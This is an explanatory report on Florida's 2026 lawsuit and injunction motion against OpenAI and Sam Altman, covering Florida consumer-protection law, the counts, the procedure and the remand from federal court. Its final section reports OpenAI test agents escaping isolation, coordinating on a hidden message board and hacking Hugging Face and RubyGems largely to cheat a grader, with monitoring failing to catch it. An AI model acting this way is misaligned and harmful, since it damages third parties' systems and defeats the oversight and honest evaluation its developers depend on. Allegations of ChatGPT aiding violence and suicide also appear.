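# Florida's September 2026 court motion to restrict ChatGPT and OpenAI's development of new models

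## The parties, the court and what a temporary injunction is

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to restrict OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, while the state's lawsuit against the company is undecided. The order he wants would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, limit the chatbot's human-like manner and stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

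### The parties and the court

The plaintiff is the Office of the Attorney General, Department of Legal Affairs, which enforces Florida's consumer-protection law. Uthmeier, a Republican, has led it since February 2025. His office is litigating the case with a private firm, Keller Postman, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). His office described the case as the first that any state had brought against OpenAI and its chief executive in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

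The defendants are five OpenAI companies and one man. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a profit-making arm in 2019 and finished a further restructuring in October 2025, so "OpenAI" is now a group of linked companies. The Florida Attorney General's Office opened the lawsuit on 1 June with its *Complaint* (2026), which alleges a role for each defendant.

| Defendant | Role that the state alleges |
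|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) | Nonprofit parent. Governs the group, sets its safety mission and publishes the "Model Specifications", its rules for developing and deploying AI products |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company. Builds, markets and distributes the products |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Subsidiary of OpenAI Group. Develops and sells ChatGPT and manages subscriptions |
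| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Subsidiary of OpenAI Group. Owns the core intellectual property |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Direct parent of OpenAI OpCo. Benefits from ChatGPT's business |

All five are Delaware companies with main offices in San Francisco. The state presumably sued the whole chain to avoid disputes over which company an order binds. For instance, the company that runs the subscriptions could shut out under-age users, but it may not be the one that decides what models to build.

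The sixth defendant is Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, who lives in California. Heading a company does not by itself make a person liable for its conduct, so the state has to connect him to that conduct. It alleges that he "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT as Floridians use it, and that he personally chose which features went into production. The state also needs these allegations to show that the court has power over him, because a Florida court has power over a Californian only if he has a sufficient connection with Florida. If a judge found Altman's part too remote from Florida, the case could continue against the companies without him.

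The court is the circuit court for Highlands County. Circuit courts are Florida's main trial courts, and the Tenth Judicial Circuit covers Highlands and the neighbouring counties of Polk and Hardee. None of the defendants is based in Highlands, but the state sued there on the ground that its claims arose there. By its count, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including thousands in the county. The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). Uthmeier filed the motion in the Highlands court two weeks after that report, and WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) confirms the date and place.

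### ChatGPT and the models behind it

Uthmeier's requests cover both ChatGPT, which is a product, and the AI models underneath it. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A company trains a model by running vast amounts of text, images and sound through a computer and adjusting the parameters until the model produces useful responses. A product is what the company builds around a finished model so that people can use it. ChatGPT is a website and mobile app with user accounts, free and paid tiers, a memory of past conversations, parental controls and safety filters.

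A product can stay the same while its model changes. ChatGPT started on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI later moved it to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family. The complaint lists two further releases in spring 2026, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. One model can also run several products, and a company can train a model and use it internally for months before any customer sees it.

A ban on minors concerns the product, because OpenAI could carry it out by changing who may open an account, without changing any model. The chatbot's human-like manner comes from both the model and the product, because training shapes how the model talks and OpenAI can adjust the result with standing instructions and design choices. The request about new models concerns work OpenAI does before Floridians have anything to use, so it is the hardest of the three to fit into a law about dealings with consumers.

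### The Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act

That law is the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), which dates from 1973. The complaint has ten counts, some under older judge-made rules such as negligence and public nuisance, but the case rests mainly on this statute. Section 501.204 prohibits deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices in trade or commerce. It requires courts to give great weight to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts have interpreted the similar federal ban.

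Under the test that Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal applied in *Attorney General v. Bilotti* (2019), a practice is deceptive if it was "likely to deceive a consumer acting reasonably in the same circumstances". The state does not have to show that a particular customer was deceived, but it does have to identify a claim or omission that a reasonable person would take as information. Courts generally allow sellers to boast. The complaint quotes Altman promoting one version of ChatGPT as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which a judge could treat as either a factual statement about reliability or ordinary salesmanship. Specific assurances to parents about safety are easier to test, because evidence can show whether they are true.

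A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. In 2003, Florida's Supreme Court described an unfair practice as one that conflicts with established public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, or causes consumers substantial injury. The FTC's newer test, which one Florida appeals court adopted in 2014, is narrower: the practice must cause substantial injury, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid it, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The choice of test could matter a lot. The newer test lets OpenAI weigh everything people gain from ChatGPT against the injury, while the older one gives more weight to public policy. The state has prepared for an argument about policy. It brought claims only under Florida law, but its complaint cites federal statutes as evidence of accepted standards.

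"Unconscionable" is the vaguest of the three words, and the Act does not define it. Courts use it most in contract law, where it describes a bargain so one-sided, and made with so little real choice for the weaker party, that a judge will not enforce it.

Section 501.207 of the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) allows the attorney general to ask a court to declare that a practice breaks the law, or to seek an injunction against anyone who "has violated, is violating, or is otherwise likely to violate" the Act. He may also sue on behalf of consumers for actual damages, meaning the loss the practice caused them. Civil penalties come under a separate section and require a wilful violation. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). With millions of users in the state, the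 total would depend far more on how a court counts violations than on the rate. The September motion does not involve penalties or damages, which have to wait for the end of the case.

Once an action is under way, section 501.207(3) allows the judge to make many further orders, from freezing assets to dissolving a company. These include "reasonable restrictions upon the future activities of any defendant" to keep it out of the same type of business. This is the section's closest wording to a limit on building new models, though OpenAI would have plenty of room to argue that such a limit is not "reasonable". Under the same subsection, an injunction takes effect "throughout the state", so an order from Highlands County would also apply in Miami. It is less clear whether the order could govern what engineers do in San Francisco.

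The state has four years from a violation to sue. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so a complaint filed in June 2026 can cover the whole period since the release. The parties can also end the case without a judgment if the attorney general accepts a written promise from OpenAI to comply. The promise would not be evidence that OpenAI had broken the law before, but a later breach of it would be strong evidence of a new violation.

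### How a temporary injunction works

Lawsuits of this size take years. A temporary injunction is a court order that makes a party do something, or stop doing something, while the case is pending. Most other American courts call it a preliminary injunction. It differs from an emergency order, which a judge may grant within hours and without hearing the other side. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) at first used the word "emergency" but was later corrected.

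The party that wants the order files a motion and supports it with evidence, usually affidavits (written statements under oath) and documents. The opponent answers with its own, and a judge, sitting without a jury, holds a hearing at which both sides can argue and call witnesses. The burden of proof lies on the party asking. In an ordinary Florida case that party has to establish four things:

- a substantial likelihood of success, meaning that it will probably win the lawsuit itself;
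- irreparable harm if the judge waits, meaning harm that a later payment could not put right;
- the lack of an adequate remedy at law, which in practice means that damages would not be enough;
- that the order would serve the public interest.

A court will normally deny the injunction if the party seeking it fails on any one of them, because an injunction burdens a defendant that no court has yet found to have done anything wrong.

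The attorney general can get a temporary injunction much more easily under FDUTPA, as *Bilotti* shows. The state had accused a group of people of working with disbarred lawyers to run a fake law firm, which allegedly took millions of dollars in advance fees from homeowners behind on their loans. A trial judge granted a temporary injunction and froze the group's assets based on affidavits and exhibits, but later dissolved the order because the state had not claimed actual damages. The Fourth District Court of Appeal reversed that decision and reinstated the injunction and the freeze. It held that because the legislature had expressly authorised the state to seek injunctions, the state only had to show a substantial likelihood of success. The state did not have to prove irreparable harm, the lack of another remedy or the public interest, and it could act even if no one had yet been harmed.

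This idea predates 2019. Syfert Injury Law Firm's *Florida Statute 501.207* (2025) lists a 1991 appeal with the same reasoning, and the legislature has not amended the section since 2006. Private parties must normally post a bond to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake, but under *Fla. Stat. § 60.08* the state posts none when it seeks an injunction under FDUTPA. This is a considerable advantage to the state against a company of OpenAI's size, because even a short halt in development could be very expensive.

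The shortcut applies only to claims under the statute, so a request based on the negligence claims alone would still have to pass the full test. Likely success can also be hard to show, because the judge must consider the defences as well as the accusations. In August 2025, for example, Uthmeier asked a federal judge for a temporary injunction against the messaging service Snapchat under a separate Florida law on children's social media accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025) reports that the judge refused because the law was probably unconstitutional and the state was therefore unlikely to win.

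FDUTPA also loosens the general rule against hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Section 501.207(7) lets the judge admit such statements to supplement other evidence if they look trustworthy and the state could not reasonably obtain anything better. That could help the state because its motion draws on press coverage, including, as Walker and Lotz note, Axios's own reporting on AI security incidents. But the state must give OpenAI advance notice of each statement, with the name and address of the person who made it, which will be difficult for news stories that rely on unnamed sources.

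If the judge grants the motion, Florida's rules of civil procedure require the order to give reasons and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant may not do. The order would bind the parties, their officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps them. OpenAI could ask the judge to dissolve or change it at any time.

Either side could also appeal the ruling without waiting for the lawsuit to end. The appeal would go to Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal, which covers Highlands County. Appellate judges presume that a ruling on a temporary injunction is correct and overturn it only for a clear abuse of discretion or a clear error, so whoever wins in the trial court has a strong advantage on appeal. A trial judge in Highlands must apply the legal test from *Bilotti*, a decision from another district, unless the Sixth District has decided otherwise, but the Sixth District's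 own judges are free to reject that test. An appeal would not automatically suspend the injunction, and OpenAI would need a separate order, called a stay, to suspend it during the appeal.

A party that disobeys an injunction risks contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge pressures the party to comply, typically with a fine that grows until it does. Criminal contempt punishes a past, deliberate breach, and for an individual such as Altman it can mean jail. Both depend on a clear order. An order requiring only that OpenAI have "guardrails" before it trained another model would be very hard to enforce, because the company could fairly say that it did not know what counted as guardrails.

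## From the April investigation to the return to state court

The lawsuit grew out of an investigation that Uthmeier announced in a video on X on 9 April 2026. He wanted answers about conduct that he said had hurt children, endangered Americans and "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting", as Fabbro reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The gunman in that shooting killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025. Uthmeier also pointed to suicides among young users and warned that China's government could use OpenAI's data against the United States, according to Jacksonville Today's *Florida's attorney general launches probe into OpenAI* (2026). His June complaint does not pursue the point about China.

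Florida had no general AI law for Uthmeier to enforce. Earlier in the year the legislature had failed to pass an "AI Bill of Rights", backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, that would have regulated AI companies. The bill advanced in the Senate but stalled in the House, whose speaker preferred to leave the subject to Congress. Uthmeier urged lawmakers to reconsider, but meanwhile had to rely on FDUTPA and older judge-made law. OpenAI can argue that a judge should not impose by injunction the kind of rules that legislators had just declined to pass. The state can answer that the legislature wrote FDUTPA broadly so that it would cover new products without a new statute each time.

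### The criminal investigation

Later in April, the Office of Statewide Prosecution, part of Uthmeier's department, also opened a criminal investigation. Its prosecutors had reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the alleged FSU gunman. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the Florida Attorney General's Office justified the investigation by noting that under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

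Prosecutors cannot charge software, so they would have to show that OpenAI itself helped, through the people who work there. Florida courts generally require a helper to have intended the crime, and chat logs alone are unlikely to prove that, since employees may never have read them. Prosecutors therefore subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to 17 April 2026 on users who threaten themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also demanded organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. They apparently wanted to know who at OpenAI was responsible for handling dangerous conversations and what those people were supposed to do about them.

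Sources differ on when this investigation began. A 1 June release from the Florida Attorney General's Office puts it in the previous month (May). *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026) dates it to April, which better fits the subpoena's end date of 17 April. The investigation was still open when the state filed its civil suit.

### The ten counts

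The state filed the complaint on the morning of 1 June. It runs to 83 pages and contains ten counts, or separate legal claims. The case number is 2026-CA-000295, which Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists in a longer form, 26000295GCAXMX. The first page reproduces an OpenAI web page for parents with the slogan "Built with safety in mind", and the state's first words in reply are "Not so."

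| Count | Legal claim | Main facts alleged |
|---|---|---|
| I | FDUTPA, unfair practices | No warnings or age checks, inadequate testing, harmful advice, features that encourage compulsive use, pretended human feelings |
| II | FDUTPA, unconscionable practices | The same practices, plus take-it-or-leave-it terms that children cannot bargain over |
| III | FDUTPA, deceptive practices | False claims about safety, reliability and testing; ChatGPT's pose as something with human characteristics |
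| IV | FDUTPA, unfair practices in breach of COPPA | Collection of data from children under 13 without notice to parents or their consent |
| V | Negligence | Unsafe design, inadequate testing, no warnings |
| VI | Gross negligence | The same failures, in conscious disregard of a known danger |
| VII | Strict liability, design defect | An unsafe design when safer ones were feasible |
| VIII | Strict liability, failure to warn | No warning about self-harm, violence, cognitive decline or addiction |
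| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers |
| X | Public nuisance | All of the above, as a danger to public health and safety |

Altman is a defendant on every count except fraud, which the state brought only against the companies. The counts vary considerably in strength. Under a Florida Supreme Court decision that the state cites, unconscionability requires both a lack of real choice and one-sided terms. The state has an argument about choice, but on the terms it mostly repeats that ChatGPT is unsafe and that OpenAI misled people, which are complaints about the product rather than the terms. The fraud count alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Fraud normally requires actual knowledge or something close to it, so showing that OpenAI "should have known" would probably not be enough.

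Strict liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the seller was careful. The state says ChatGPT is a product under that law. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot is a service, or that product law does not cover the words it generates. The state's right to sue is also in question, because negligence and product claims usually belong to the injured person. The state relies on the attorney general's power to bring such claims when the public interest requires it.

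None of these difficulties affects the deception and unfairness counts, which matter most for a temporary injunction. Florida asks the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct only in the four FDUTPA counts and the nuisance count, and seeks money in the rest.

### The shooting and the suicides

The FSU shooting is the complaint's main Florida case. According to the state, Ikner asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious, and the chatbot discussed what makes a shooting draw national coverage. It also answered his question about when the student union was busiest. Less than a day before the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. The state alleges that minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun used to kill Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba. The complaint says six people were injured, while Jacksonville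 Today reported five.

The state's prosecutors have read the logs, but the complaint takes nearly all its quotations from a private lawsuit that one victim's widow filed in May. Allegations in that lawsuit aren't proof, so the state would need to give the judge the logs themselves. OpenAI denies in the private suit that it could have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

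To prove negligence, the state must show that ChatGPT's answers were a cause of the deaths, which is hard if Ikner could have found the same facts with a search engine. The FDUTPA count requires less proof about the shooting. If OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT was safe while knowing that it would help a user plan violence, that statement could be deceptive whether or not the help affected the shooting on 17 April.

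The complaint also describes the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The state alleges that the chatbot gave him information that helped him end his life, advised him on how to avoid drawing attention and wrote a suicide note for him. When he considered leaving a sign that his family might notice, the chatbot allegedly urged him not to. These allegations also come from a private suit, which his parents filed in California in August 2025.

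The state then gives shorter accounts of killings, suicides and delusions in which it says ChatGPT played a part. One concerns two University of South Florida graduate students who died in 2026. The state alleges that the suspect had asked ChatGPT about disposing of bodies. Several of the other events happened outside Florida, including in Maine, Las Vegas and British Columbia. These may help show what OpenAI knew about its product, but the state will need to tie the violations it alleges to consumers in Florida.

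### Safety claims and testing

In the deception count, the state contrasts what OpenAI told the public with what it says the company knew. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and described safety as core to its mission. Its advertisements showed people using ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm, repair cars and manage their health, but the state says the ads did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The complaint cites a study by broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. That figure covers several companies' assistants, so it is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

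To show what OpenAI knew, the state quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model could produce "advice on committing crimes" when given unsafe requests. This is good evidence of knowledge, but OpenAI can point out that it published the warning. The state's best reply is that parents choosing an app do not read technical reports.

The allegations about testing concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the state, OpenAI learned that Google was about to launch a competing model, moved its own launch to the day before, and replaced months of safety testing with one week. The company's preparedness team, which checks new models for catastrophic risks, later said its process had been "squeezed". The state also alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to keep advanced AI under control,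 gave it 1–2%, and later dissolved the team.

The complaint connects this rushed launch to the deaths by saying that Raine and several others used GPT-4o. It adds that OpenAI has admitted the model was "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update that it released and withdrew in late April 2025, after Raine had died. The admission therefore supports the general claim that OpenAI released an overly flattering model, but it is weaker evidence about Raine's conversations than the complaint suggests.

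### Children's data and dependence

The state says tens of thousands of Florida's ChatGPT users are under 13. COPPA requires an online service to notify a parent and get verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. According to the complaint, OpenAI does neither. People can use the free version without an account, and the company allegedly starts collecting data as soon as they type. Those who register can enter a false date of birth, and ChatGPT's memory feature then stores what they reveal about themselves.

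COPPA covers only services directed to children and those whose operators have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, so the state relies on the second test and infers OpenAI's knowledge largely from widespread reporting that children use chatbots. OpenAI can argue that knowing some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is one. Internal records could settle the question, for example if they showed that staff had identified under-age accounts and left them open.

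The complaint offers broad but uneven evidence on dependence. It cites a Drexel University study that found all six standard components of behavioural addiction, including withdrawal and relapse, in teenagers' accounts of their chatbot use. The study took those accounts from Reddit posts about companion chatbots rather than ChatGPT, and teenagers who post about overuse are not typical users. A four-week MIT Media Lab study did examine ChatGPT, and found that people who spent more time on it each day were lonelier and socialised less. Heavy use might be a cause of this isolation or a result of it.

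Another MIT study recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who relied on an AI model. The state uses it to allege "cognitive decline", a large claim to base on a writing exercise. To show deception, the state may not need to prove decline, because it could argue that OpenAI should have disclosed a credible risk even if scientists had not yet measured it well.

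The complaint links users' dependence on ChatGPT to OpenAI's financial interests. It alleges that OpenAI designed the chatbot to agree with users, speak in the first person and imitate emotion because longer conversations yield more training data and paid subscriptions. Of the June allegations, this one most directly supports the later request about the chatbot's human-like manner.

### Why the state sued Altman personally

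Fourteen pages of the complaint, about a sixth of it, cover Altman and what he and OpenAI knew. The state needs to show that he took part in the alleged violations, or controlled them while knowing about them. Its most useful allegation is that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. It also alleges that in December 2022 he told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. According to the state, he told a colleague in 2023 that the company's lawyers had said a model did not need a safety review, but the general counsel was "confused" about where he got that idea.

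If the state can prove these events, they would support a finding of gross negligence, which requires conscious disregard of a danger, and make it easier to obtain an order that binds Altman by name. Much of the rest of the complaint is about his character. It describes how employees at his first start-up twice tried to remove him, and how OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 for not being candid. He returned within days. Courts generally do not admit evidence of past bad behavior to prove that someone behaved badly again, so a judge may disregard most of this history.

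The sourcing is another weakness. The state took much of the material from a New Yorker article published on 6 April 2026, three days before Uthmeier announced his investigation, and some of that article's sources are anonymous. Other parts have stronger sources, such as sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

### What the state asked for

In its complaint, Florida asks for a jury trial, damages, civil penalties, legal costs and three permanent injunctions. The first would forbid the practices that violate FDUTPA or create a nuisance. The second would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 unless it follows rules copied closely from COPPA. The third would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, welcomed the suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*,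 arguing that "No law has an AI exemption".

The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. Suppose, for illustration, that a court found OpenAI had wilfully collected data through 10,000 children's accounts in Florida. If it counted one violation per account, the total would be $100 million at the maximum of $10,000 per violation. The total would rise to $500 million if the court counted five conversations per account as separate violations, or fall to $10,000 if it treated the whole practice as a single violation. FDUTPA treats a violation as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI set out to break the law.

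Even $100 million would not be much to OpenAI. Waagmeester puts ChatGPT's revenue at $2 billion a month, or $100 million about every day and a half. An order to change the product or stop building new models could cost the company far more.

The June complaint did not include most of what Uthmeier sought in September. Each of the four FDUTPA counts alleges that irreparable injury will occur unless the court restrains OpenAI "temporarily and permanently", but the formal list of requests at the end includes only permanent orders. The table compares the September motion's three main requests with the complaint.

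| September request | Already in the June complaint | New in September |
|---|---|---|
| Keep minors off ChatGPT | Allegations about missing age checks; a request for parental consent before OpenAI collects data from under-13s | A bar on everyone under 18, whatever their parents think |
| Limit human-like manner | Allegations that first-person language and imitated emotion are unfair and deceptive | A specific order about these features |
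| No new models without independent guardrails | Allegations of rushed testing and dissolved safety teams | Any limit on developing models, and any requirement of outside safeguards |

The request about human-like manner has the closest link to the complaint, because a general order against the alleged practices would already cover it. The request about new models has the weakest link, because the complaint is about a chatbot that OpenAI had already released to consumers, and none of the relief it requests would stop the company from training another model. OpenAI could argue that a temporary order should not go further than the final judgment the state seeks. The state could respond by amending its complaint or by relying on its closing request for any other relief the court finds appropriate.

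### OpenAI's public answer

OpenAI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press on the day of the filing, according to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). It did send NPR a statement, which Waagmeester quotes. "We believe minors need significant protection," the company said, listing protections it had built, including age prediction, a more restrictive version of ChatGPT for young users and tools for parents.

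The statement concerns the state's weakest factual point. The complaint says that ChatGPT's free version has no age check "whatsoever" and criticises the parental controls that OpenAI added in September 2025, but it does not discuss age prediction. A judge would want to know how well the age-prediction software works before deciding whether OpenAI had left children unprotected. However, the quoted statement does not address the FSU shooting, the testing of GPT-4o or Altman's conduct.

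### The transfer to federal court

OpenAI's first major step in the litigation was to remove the case to federal court on 2 July, which a defendant can do by filing a notice, without a judge's permission. The case went to the Fort Pierce courthouse and Judge Aileen Cannon, whom President Trump appointed in 2020, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

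Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases, including many disputes between citizens of different states. But a state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI could not rely on its California citizenship. It needed a claim that arose under federal law, and it chose Count IV, which concerned children's data. If that count belonged in federal court, the court could hear the other nine too.

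Count IV combines state and federal law. FDUTPA treats a breach of any law against unfair or deceptive practices as a breach of FDUTPA itself. The state says that COPPA is such a law and that OpenAI broke it. To win on this count, the state must prove a breach of COPPA, although Florida law provides the right to sue, the penalties and the injunction. OpenAI argued that the count arose under federal law regardless of how the state labeled it. It also said that applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" was a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

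Florida asked Cannon on 10 July to send the case back to state court. Its motion called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The state pointed to a paragraph in its complaint that disclaims any federal claim, and asked the court to make OpenAI pay its legal fees from the move to federal court. It also argued that COPPA was only one of several theories behind the suit. That is true of the suit as a whole but does not help much with Count IV, which is based only on COPPA.

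Past US Supreme Court decisions favoured the state. A claim normally arises under the law that creates the right to sue, which here is FDUTPA. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families sued a drug company under state negligence law, partly because it had allegedly broken a federal labelling statute. The Court held that borrowing the federal standard did not make the claim federal. It has since allowed exceptions, and in *Gunn v. Minton* (2013) it set out the conditions. The case must turn on a disputed federal issue, the issue must matter to the federal system as a whole, and hearing such cases must not upset the division of work between federal and state courts. The last condition is a serious obstacle for OpenAI's argument because many state consumer laws borrow federal standards. If each borrowing created a federal case, much of ordinary state enforcement would move to federal court.

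OpenAI had one argument that the drug company lacked. Congress created no private right to sue under the labelling statute, but COPPA expressly lets state attorneys general sue in federal court. OpenAI could argue that Florida was enforcing COPPA while avoiding the court Congress had chosen for such suits. Still, a plaintiff with both state and federal claims available may usually bring only the state ones.

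Uthmeier's predecessor, Ashley Moody, had sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, directly under COPPA in a federal court in Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss* (2024) records that Meta objected to the location. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that the judge agreed the COPPA claim could not be heard in Florida, because the statute generally requires a suit where the defendant is located. Uthmeier avoided the same problem with OpenAI by using COPPA only as a standard within FDUTPA.

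### The September order and what followed

Both sides finished their written arguments on 31 July, and the court ruled several weeks later. On 10 September, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) that the federal court had found it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law. The court also found that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under that doctrine, Congress has replaced state law so thoroughly in a few areas that any claim in them is federal, even if the plaintiff relies only on state law.

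The order settled only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still raise ordinary federal preemption as a defence in Highlands County. COPPA overrides inconsistent state liability and allows even young children to use a service if their parents consent, so the company could argue that a ban on all minors conflicts with it. OpenAI can also rely on the First Amendment, which state judges must also apply. It generally cannot appeal an order that returns a case to state court for lack of jurisdiction.

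The return still helped the state considerably. Once a defendant removes a case to federal court, the state court must stop work on it, so for about ten weeks no judge in Highlands County could have granted an injunction. Uthmeier could have asked Cannon for one, but only while arguing that she lacked jurisdiction. A federal judge would also have followed federal procedure and might have required proof of irreparable harm, which Florida's appeal court did not require of the state in *Bilotti*. In the Snapchat case, Florida failed to get back to state court, Bloomberg Government reports, and the federal judge who kept the case then refused the injunction.

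New Mexico's case against Meta showed what a state might gain by staying in its own courts. The state kept its state-law case out of federal court, and in August 2026 it won a $567 million order to remedy a public nuisance, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware. Florida's complaint also includes a nuisance claim, though the harms and evidence are different.

Uthmeier filed his motion on 28 September, 18 days after the first report of the order. Rohrer noted in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) that the motion is part of the case Uthmeier opened in June rather than a new lawsuit.

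## The AI agent incidents and OpenAI's calls to slow down, summer 2026

The complaint of 1 June described a chatbot that allegedly gave people dangerous answers and encouraged them to depend on it. By late September the state could also point to OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. A chatbot asked about health spending writes a reply, whereas an agent can search websites, download files and run programs, often without a person approving each step.

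A chatbot can hurt customers only after its release, but an agent can damage a stranger's computers while its developer is still training or testing it. Keeping a dangerous model off the market would not prevent that, which helps explain why a consumer-protection motion now covers OpenAI's research. Stan lists four incidents that the motion cites: a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. The RubyGems attack happened before the state filed its complaint, but the public learned of its link to OpenAI only in September.

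### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead they got around those limits, set up a shared message board and looked for answers on other companies' systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Over the following days they ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform.

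OpenAI says the agents were mostly trying to cheat. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer but carried on because they wrongly expected the grading software to check how they had found it. The break-in therefore did not raise their scores. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training had reinforced it. Some agents declined to take part, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical" in its recorded reasoning.

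Hugging Face replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. OpenAI says the events did not affect its own customers' data.

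Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag unusual activity on its own network until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. Staff linked the activity to the breach the next day, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. This part of the episode is probably the most useful to the state, because it comes from OpenAI's own investigation and concerns human decisions.

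OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". Two outside organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately and published their own report. OpenAI also reported that, in later tests, running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That helps OpenAI defend ChatGPT, but it also means the company was testing its research models with far weaker protections than its customers get. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

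### The attack on RubyGems

On 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of reusable code for the Ruby programming language. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They found that the agents had also run code on a related documentation site and tried to steal users' access keys, but they could not tell whether any theft succeeded. The total for May was more than 2,000 packages, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026).

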